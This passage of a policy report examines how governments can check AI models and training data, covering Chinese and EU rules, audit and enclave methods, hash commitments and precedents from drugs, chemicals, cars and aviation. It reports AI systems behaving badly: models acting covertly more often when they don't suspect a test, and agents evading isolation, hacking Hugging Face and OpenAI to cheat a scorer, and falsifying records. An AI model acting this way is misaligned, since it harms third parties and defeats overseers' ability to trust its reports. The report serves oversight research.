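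The details come from TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 and takes much the same approach. Under TC260-003, the company first samples each source of training data and must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96 percent of them must pass. Software also checks at least a tenth of the set, where the pass rate must be at least 98 percent.

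The company tests the model's answers in a similar way. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, samples at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the sample. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

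The developer, or a firm it hires, carries out this assessment. The developer submits the report to its provincial internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the instructions it gave to the people who labeled its data. The provincial office sends the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator. Officials also test the models by asking them questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one Hangzhou company had failed at first for reasons that weren't very clear to its staff, and that the process took months.

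The public sees very little of this. The Cyberspace Administration publishes each listed service's name, provider, province and filing date, but not its test results or details of its training data. It had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. In a 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du found the same pattern in China's earlier registry of algorithms. Companies had to tell the regulator about their datasets and assess their own security, but the published entries left out most of this information.

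It is also hard to tell how strictly officials apply the rules. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules look tough but regulators enforce them lightly, because the government wants its AI companies to succeed.

### Forbidden content and dangerous abilities

Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might write, such as text that undermines national unity, promotes violence, discriminates, infringes copyright or reveals personal information. The tests check whether a model gives acceptable answers with its safeguards in place. A model capable of breaking into a power station's computers might therefore pass if it gave acceptable answers and refused the questions on the list.

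The data checks are equally unlikely to reveal dangerous knowledge. If one document in every million in a training set explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 0.4 percent chance of including at least one. Software that scans a tenth of the data would find some of them, but only if it were programmed to look for them. Sampling works much better for common problems such as pornography or insults, which a model could learn from many thousands of pages.

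TC260-003 tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for models that help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test, sample size or pass mark for these dangers. Officials could still ask about them, because the Measures let inspectors require a company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical support. Chinese security agencies may already test for such abilities in private, but the filing system provides no evidence either way.

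The EU's rules target dangerous abilities much better than China's, since developers must assess the risks from those abilities and the AI Office can run its own tests. China's system has the advantage of covering nearly every public chatbot before launch, whereas a developer in Europe can release a model first and answer questions only if the AI Office asks them.

### When the developer is abroad

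China's regulators can summon a Chinese developer's staff and inspect its offices. They deal with foreign developers mainly by keeping them out. The Measures allow officials to have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules, and TC260-003 required companies building a public service on someone else's model to use one that the authorities had on file. These rules let China control which models its public can easily use, but officials learn nothing from them about the abilities of American models, which could still affect China.

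Europe wants to use American models, so it has to get information from companies whose staff and servers are mostly elsewhere. The act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. This gives officials access to the documents but not to the model. Articles 91 and 92 give them no right to enter a data center, even one in Europe, so a developer could refuse access and keep the model, though it would face fines and perhaps a ban on sales.

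These penalties are serious for OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn a lot of money in Europe, but they matter much less to a company that gives its weights away and has no European business. The Commission could fine such a company, but it might never collect the money, and it could not recall the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. AIAL found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models.

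The developer's own government can also block access. If the Commission demanded access to an American model while a US export order forbade it, the developer would have to break one of the two laws. It would almost certainly obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives and controls the country where the weights are stored. This conflict is most likely over the models best at hacking, because those are the ones Washington has restricted. The Commission could then ban the model from the European market, but that would not protect a European hospital from an attacker who used it outside Europe.

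## Can a government check a model without taking possession of it?

A government may be unable to make a foreign developer hand over its model, or may not want to guard a copy. It can still try to check the model using methods designed to leave the weights and training data with the company. Some of these methods also aim to hide the government's questions from the developer. Governments already use the simpler methods, but others have worked only in small trials.

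### Black-box and white-box tests

In a black-box test, officials only ask the model questions and grade its answers. This requires little beyond the experts' time and reveals none of the model's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because the answers are evidence about the actual system.

No number of safe answers proves that a model can't give a harmful one. If testers send a model 3,000 questions sampled at random from ordinary use and get no harmful answers, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such questions would get one. Within that limit, a service that answers 100 million questions a day could still give almost 100,000 harmful answers. The test is even less informative about people who try to get harmful answers, because their questions aren't a random sample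 of ordinary use.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access. This access, they said, lets auditors search for failures systematically instead of guessing, and bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed by training the model a little further.

White-box access can provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose a government worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box testers can compare the answers it gives to each group, but only for the questions they think to ask. White-box testers can check whether the model's activations contain information about the user's politics. If they can't find any, the model is much less likely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

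Newer results are less favorable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looked for hidden behaviors in a set of models, using different tools each time. The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. On one group of models, five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on another they made almost no difference. This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, since a tester with white-box access can still ask the model questions, but it weakens the case for making a developer accept the extra risk whenever a government wants to test a model.

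That risk grows as testers get more access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of secrets. Grey-box access carries some of these risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can see the probabilities of a model's possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

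The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results. Testers also need enough time to use this access. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

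### Models that recognize a test

Tests of behavior are useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. Removing passages where the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A black-box tester who relied on the 13.2 percent figure would have badly underestimated the model's tendency to act covertly.

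Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but the reasoning doesn't always mention this. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned such a suspicion in 0.8 percent of cases, while its internal activations showed signs of it in 6.5 percent. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than before.

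This is a better argument for white-box access than the general one, because a tester who can only ask the model questions can't see the awareness or suppress it. Apollo Research has an interest in such access because testing models is its business, but Anthropic's own figures also support the argument. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. A government that adopted this rule wouldn't have to guess which tools evaluators will need for the next model.

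### Inspectors on the company's premises

A developer can set up secure computers on its premises, where inspectors run white-box tests and leave with only the results the agreement allows. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Illinois will let developers impose a similar condition on auditors who read their documents.

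These inspections can establish as much as any other white-box test if the inspectors have enough time and can choose what to run. They are expensive for both sides, because the government needs experts who can travel and the developer has to assign staff to help them. The government also has to enter its questions on the company's machines, which may be unacceptable if the questions are classified. CAISI's agreements provide for tests in classified environments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, but those tests may require the developer to let a copy of its model leave the building.

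Inspectors could also work remotely by sending programs to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return the results but not the weights. They could practice on a mock model first. However, results that include certain combinations of the model's internal numbers would let an inspector reconstruct parts of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over requests for such results. In 2024 they considered how to design a system that is both flexible and secure an open research problem.

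Keeping sensitive material at the developer's site also protects it from weaknesses in the evaluator's security. In August, the independent evaluator METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, METR accidentally left open a route to unpublished test data while attackers were probing its systems. Some of the data came from nonpublic models or models without safeguards, though METR believes the attackers didn't reach the data.

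### Auditors who report only their findings

An auditor can read a company's records and interview its staff, then report only its conclusions to the government and the public. The most detailed public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it computing credits, and it used about $400,000 worth.

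The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into by the required method. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its own systems, but the evidence of the agents' motive was in OpenAI's records.

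METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough of those records. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that selection's limitations, OpenAI shared 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Regulators could use the same check wherever a company keeps two sets of records that should match.

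Complete records can still be wrong. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small experiments. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. With more time, investigators could have another company's model repeat the analysis and look into any disagreements.

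OpenAI restricted the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded the agents' use of message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

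OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. But METR acknowledges that it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

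In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Another noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. Both have a point. The findings are detailed and embarrassing enough that OpenAI clearly didn't dictate them, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI can safely resume such tests would need answers to the questions excluded from the investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's fixes. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR did not check the report.

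This type of audit has worked at a leading developer, but only by invitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. A government could make the audit more independent by choosing the auditor and the questions. The company could still ask to keep a trade secret out of the published report, but could not withhold it from the investigation.

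### Tests that neither side can read

A government's test questions may be as secret as the model. If they get into the training data of the company's next model, even by accident, that model's score on the test becomes meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to evaluators' need for secrecy.

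One solution uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave, and both sides ask it for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and uploads nothing unless they match.
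3. The developer uploads the model, and the government uploads its questions and grading program.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run, parts of which may be hidden, and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the agreement specifies.

If done properly, this proves that the approved software produced the score from the model and questions the two sides uploaded. It still requires trusting the hardware's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges.

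The first trial with a government institute involved UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once it was set up. The trial showed that a company and a government could jointly control a test, but neither risked exposing secrets because the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public.

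In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts to test whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would produce content harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested the same model with prompts that no model had seen before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

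Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required, according to Trask and colleagues. The legal agreements and code reviews take much more effort. The method isn't ready for the largest models, since the tests ran on a single chip and a frontier model would have to run across many machines.

The protection also had gaps. Google couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the software that ran its model, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google owned the computers and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's certificate, even though the system was supposed to make trusting Google unnecessary. A government could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud and having someone else verify the certificate.

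A developer could refuse to take part even if the enclave worked perfectly. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects the model's owner could reject any question, and they suggest that the law require companies to allow important research. They also argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That seems right for small models and simple tests, but premature for a frontier model that runs on hundreds of chips.

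A good test result is also of little use if the company then releases a different model. A developer could give the government a fingerprint of the tested weights, and an enclave running the public service could later produce a fingerprint of the weights in use for comparison. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes work on confidential computing by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic, but reports a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Even if the weights match, the released model could behave differently from the tested one if the company changes its filters, instructions or tools.

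### Fingerprints of a training run

Fingerprints can also help a government check what went into a model. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can make another file with the same fingerprint. A developer can "commit" to its training data by giving a regulator the data's fingerprint before training starts.

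*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree, which combines the fingerprints of many files into one. A toy version with two-digit fingerprints could combine two of them by multiplying the first by three, adding the second and keeping the last two digits.

Suppose a developer has four files with the fingerprints 41, 16, 58 and 73. It combines two fingerprints by tripling the first, adding the second and keeping the last two digits. Files 1 and 2 give 39, because 3 × 41 + 16 = 139. Files 3 and 4 give 47, because 3 × 58 + 73 = 247. Combining 39 and 47 gives 64, because 3 × 39 + 47 = 164. The developer sends 64 to the regulator and keeps the files.

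Six months later, the regulator asks to see file 3. The developer hands it over with the fingerprint of file 4 (73) and the combined fingerprint of files 1 and 2 (39), so the regulator doesn't need to see the other three files. If file 3 is the original, its fingerprint is 58. The regulator combines 58 with 73 to get 47, then combines 39 with 47 to get 64, which matches the earlier number. If the developer has removed some embarrassing documents from file 3, its fingerprint might now be 22. Files 3 and 4 then give 39 and the final number is 56, so the regulator knows that something has changed.

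But suppose the developer also trained the model on a fifth file, full of pirated books, and left it out of the record from the start. The final number is still 64, and every check succeeds. A commitment shows that the record hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the record was complete.

A regulator can look for undeclared data by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to those too. The regulator then takes one saved version, trains it on the data listed for the next stretch, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next saved version. If the developer used other data in that stretch, the two should differ. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains that the check must also cover the start of training, since a developer could train on a private dataset before the declared one.

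Repeating the whole training run would cost about as much as the original. *OVIG* (2026) proposes checking only stretches chosen at random after the developer has made its commitment. Suppose a run has 100 stretches and the developer used undeclared data in five of them. A regulator that repeats ten has about a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the five. To raise the chance to 95 percent, it would have to repeat 45, at nearly half the cost of training the model.

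The regulator also has to see the weights and data for the parts of training it reruns, so this method alone doesn't keep everything secret. The regulator could do the reruns on the developer's premises, or perhaps eventually in an enclave.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that requires less computation. A model predicts text it has trained on better than text it has not seen, and this advantage is strongest just after it trains on the text. A regulator can therefore test a saved version of the model on the data that the developer says it had just used. If the model shows no advantage, the developer's record of its training data is probably false. In experiments, the paper's methods caught a wide range of false records, including every type that earlier researchers had described.

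Researchers are still working out how to make such records practical for large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording every training step as a compact fingerprint, because a full record would be far too long. There seems to be no public case of a government using any of these methods on a frontier model. But developers could start committing to their data now, since calculating fingerprints takes little compute compared with training and no one can credibly backdate a commitment.

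### Evidence the company doesn't control

Employees are probably the best source of information about a missing file or an undisclosed model, because some of them worked on it. A tip also makes technical checks much more efficient. If an engineer tells a regulator which dataset the company left out and when the company trained on it, the regulator can repeat that stretch of training instead of repeating ten chosen at random.

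Whistleblowers take a large personal risk. One employee may also misunderstand a project that several teams worked on, so a regulator should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The regulator needs a legal way to receive trade secrets from employees, since the documents that would prove an allegation are often confidential.

Records of computing power can also help officials check whether a company has declared all its training runs. Suppose a company's cluster can perform 10²⁰ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity for 60 days, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company has declared only one training run, of 10²⁶ operations, about half the work is unexplained. The rest may have gone to failed experiments or customers' requests, but officials would know to ask about it.

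A developer that rents its computers can't easily alter the cloud company's records, but one that owns its data centers supplies the figures itself. Chips could eventually produce records that are hard to forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that a trustworthy record from one chip may not be enough, because developers train large models on many chips.

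Victims also have their own evidence, and Hugging Face's records helped to check OpenAI's account. OpenAI told METR that it had ended the investigation period on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. Hugging Face separately reported that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matched the transcripts. The agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and no outside victim could provide a similar check on that attack.

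## What happened when other industries had to give regulators their data?

Long before AI, governments made companies hand over facts that only the companies had, such as how well a drug worked, how toxic a chemical was or how much pollution a car produced. What regulators learned depended heavily on whether a company needed their permission to sell its product.

### Drugs: the regulator knew more than doctors did

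An American drug maker can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To get approval, the company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. For a long time, companies had much more freedom over which results to publish in medical journals.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published with their disappointing results intact. A doctor who read all the published trials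 would have thought that 94 percent had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* reports that, in a set of 105 trials, ten failed trials appeared successful in print because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or replaced the main measure of success with a secondary one. Readers couldn't have detected this from the articles, but the FDA's reviewers could because companies had to register their trials with the agency in advance.

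Companies may not deserve all the blame, since Turner's group couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the bad results or journal editors had rejected them. Either way, doctors were prescribing the drugs on incomplete evidence while a government agency had the rest of the evidence.

New rules required public registration of trials from 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47 percent, up from 11 percent for the older drugs by the same paper's count). They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had for the older drugs.

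The rules probably contributed, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them easier to publish. The improvement was uneven. The FDA reviewed seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, and judged two positive and five negative. Journals published only the two positive trials. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of the other five, so the registration rules may have come too late to cover them.

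Giving a regulator complete data doesn't inform the public unless another rule requires publication. An AI developer could give CAISI every test result and publish only the favorable ones, leaving its customers in the same position as those doctors. A public register of planned tests would at least let outsiders notice when a result was missing.

### Chemicals: asking for data without a license

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) much less leverage over industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical first. If the EPA did nothing within the review period, usually 90 days, the company could start making the chemical.

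The EPA could make companies test a chemical only by writing a regulation. To do that, it had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or companies made a lot of it and people might be exposed. In 2005 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the process could take two to ten years. The EPA had required tests for only 185 of about 82,000 chemicals. It relied heavily on companies volunteering to test, but they had not agreed to test 300 of the chemicals it had identified as high-volume.

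The EPA often needed evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. A drug maker that withholds a trial risks its approval, but a chemical company that did no tests could usually keep selling, so the missing information hindered the EPA rather than the company.

Companies often claimed that the information they did provide was confidential. GAO reported that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals included something the company claimed was a business secret. According to GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act*, the EPA reviewed 351 health and safety studies between September 1990 and May 1991 and challenged the secrecy claims in 77 of them. The companies amended their claims in all 77. One company had claimed secrecy for the names and locations in a study that it had already given to its workers' union.

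Another company reported a possible serious danger from a chemical but wanted to keep its own name and the chemical's name secret, saying it hoped to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" (Denison 2010, *Worse than we thought*). Richard Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, but he was describing a study that the EPA had commissioned.

These claims took companies almost no effort and carried little risk. Until 1982, a company had to justify a secrecy claim for a new chemical upfront, and about 70 percent of notices kept the chemical's identity secret. The EPA then dropped that requirement, and by 1990 the share had risen to 92 percent. A separate law on toxic emissions required companies to justify each claim upfront and have a senior official sign it, and it imposed penalties for false claims. In 1988, companies filed more than 70,000 forms under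 that law and made 23 secrecy claims.

That contrast somewhat exaggerates the effect of the rules. The emissions law covered a few hundred well-known chemicals. Industry representatives pointed out to the EPA that the name of a new chemical, by comparison, can reveal to competitors where a company's research is heading. But most of these representatives also accepted that companies were making improper claims.

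Secrecy also kept information from other officials who could have used it. The EPA had to protect these files about as carefully as documents classified "secret", so staff in other federal agencies often didn't ask for them. State officials generally had no right to see them. When companies and the EPA let Illinois study some of the data, the state found possible violations by companies that had given the EPA information they should also have given the state.

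Before Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016, the EPA challenged about 14 confidentiality claims a year. It must now review, within 90 days, every claim that keeps secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, plus at least a quarter of most other confidentiality claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports final decisions on 10,693 cases received between June 2016 and April 2025. The agency approved 61 percent in full, denied 28 percent and approved the rest in part.

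Most confidentiality claims also expire after ten years unless the company explains why it still needs secrecy, according to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). The first claims reached that limit in June 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation* (2026) reports that the EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027. The EPA has to review every extension request, and it has told companies that it will not release the information before it finishes that review (EPA, 2026).

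The lesson is that regulators should require companies to justify secrecy claims when they make them, and should check those justifications. Under American state laws on frontier models, developers must explain their redactions, but officials have no routine right to see the redacted text. The EPA, by contrast, had the full documents when it challenged a claim. It approved most of the claims it decided after the reform, so a rule that rejected every claim would have exposed many real secrets.

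### Pesticides: paying for a competitor's tests

With limited exceptions, no one may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA registers it. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* requires the applicant to supply the complete formula and, if the agency asks, a full description of its tests and their results. Ordinary confidentiality can't resolve what happens when a second company wants to sell the same chemical. Making it repeat the tests is wasteful, but letting it rely on the first company's tests for free is unfair.

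Congress solved this by separating the use of data from the ownership of it. Suppose a company submits its tests on a new weedkiller in 2010 and the EPA registers the product in 2012:

- Until 2022, ten years after registration, no competitor may rely on the tests without the company's permission.
- From 2022 to 2025, a competitor may rely on them if it offers to pay.
- After 2025, fifteen years after the company submitted the tests, anyone may rely on them for free.

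The competitor can cite the tests in its application without needing a copy, because the EPA consults its own files. If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can take the dispute to binding arbitration. A competitor that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and an original owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. The EPA takes no part in the dispute and doesn't delay its decision while the companies settle the price, according to its *Pesticide Registration Manual* and the statute. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of arrangement in *Monsanto*.

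A government could pay AI developers for some information in a similar way. For example, a company that had spent heavily on a test of whether models help people make pathogens could receive a fee each time officials used that test on a rival's model. The test's results would be harder to reuse. The old weedkiller tests still apply to the second company's product because it contains the same active ingredient, but two separately trained AI models may behave very differently.

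The scheme also depends on registration. The second company pays because the EPA will otherwise keep its product off the market. An AI testing body that couldn't keep products off the market would have to pay the fee itself or persuade the rival to pay.

### Cars: software that recognized the test

Car makers must also get the EPA to certify that a model meets emissions limits before they sell it in the United States. They run most of the tests themselves, in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a published sequence of speeds.

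In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured what three diesel cars emitted on the road. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that hoped to show European regulators that diesels sold in America were clean. The researchers put a portable gas analyzer in each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove around California. They also drove one car to Seattle and back.

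Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens had met the limit when the researchers tested them on rollers at the California air regulator's laboratory.

Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems. It updated the software in a recall, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much.

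Volkswagen explained why its diesels polluted more on the road than in tests only after the EPA and California said they would not approve its 2016 models until it did. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the tests. The EPA said in a notice of violation that month that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit and that about 482,000 of them were on American roads. Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

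Volkswagen had submitted test results for every one of these car models, and the results accurately measured what the cars did on the rollers. Regulators therefore need measurements taken in conditions the company didn't choose and the product can't recognize. AI testers already face this problem, since AI models sometimes behave better when their input looks like a test. It may be even harder to solve for AI, because a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, but an honest AI developer could submit equally misleading results.

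Outsiders would also find it harder to repeat the West Virginia experiment on an AI model. Anyone could buy or rent a Jetta and test it on the road. Outsiders can pay for access to a released model, but usually only with its safeguards on, and they can't get access to a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Aviation: telling someone who can't punish you

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

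The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports of aviation mistakes in 1975. Pilots were wary because the FAA could suspend their licenses for what they admitted. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. The system has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 arriving annually in recent years.

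Someone who reports gets limited protection. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it

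The FAA also cannot use the reports themselves as evidence for penalties, unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators. Airlines must already report accidents to those investigators, so the voluntary system supplements that duty with reports of near misses.

A rise in reports about one airport may not mean that the airport has become more dangerous, because people choose what to report and some report mainly to protect themselves. But a few detailed reports can still reveal a confusing chart before it contributes to a fatal accident.

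People report more of their mistakes when the recipient doesn't punish them and the protection has clear limits. The White House took almost the opposite approach when it demanded AI incident reports in October 2026. But protecting AI companies is a separate proposal, because the aviation system mainly protects individuals who made an honest mistake, while a company that let its agents reach the internet may have deliberately chosen to do so to save time or money.

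Anonymity would also be much harder to preserve in AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can hide who filed a report by removing the name and flight number. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone who follows the industry could identify the company from a description of the incident.

### How far the comparison holds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses pesticides as an example of regulation that protected the public without ruining an industry. It also cautions that AI changes many times faster than cars did. The EPA could spend two to ten years on one testing rule because the chemical would still be the same at the end, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in about three months. A law that listed specific AI tests would soon be out of date, so lawmakers would probably have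 to let an agency change the list without starting again each time.

Some AI secrets are also easier to share because the technology changes faster. A pesticide test can stay valuable for fifteen years, but last year's mixture of training data may be worth much less to a competitor than this year's. Secrecy claims for AI could therefore expire much sooner than the ten years allowed for chemicals.

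The second difference is that AI models can be copied in full. Pesticide makers give the EPA their complete formulas, but a thief would still need a factory, raw materials and a way to sell the product. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only suitable computers to run it. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments can control pesticides within their borders, but software crosses borders easily. The older cases are therefore a good precedent for making developers hand over test results and records, but a poor one for weights.

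AI also has fewer agreed measures of harm. The West Virginia researchers could say that a car emitted 15 times the limit because the limit was a number and there was an agreed way to measure the gas. Turner's group could call a trial negative because the FDA had judged it against its planned main outcome. Bommasani and colleagues describe AI evaluation as "nascent and ad hoc", without common standards for measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. A regulator that received every test result from two developers might still be unable to tell which model was more dangerous.

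This problem comes partly from having little data. If developers had to submit test results in a common format, regulators could compare which tests had predicted trouble and which had missed it. But for the first few years, these reports would be much harder to interpret than drug trial results.

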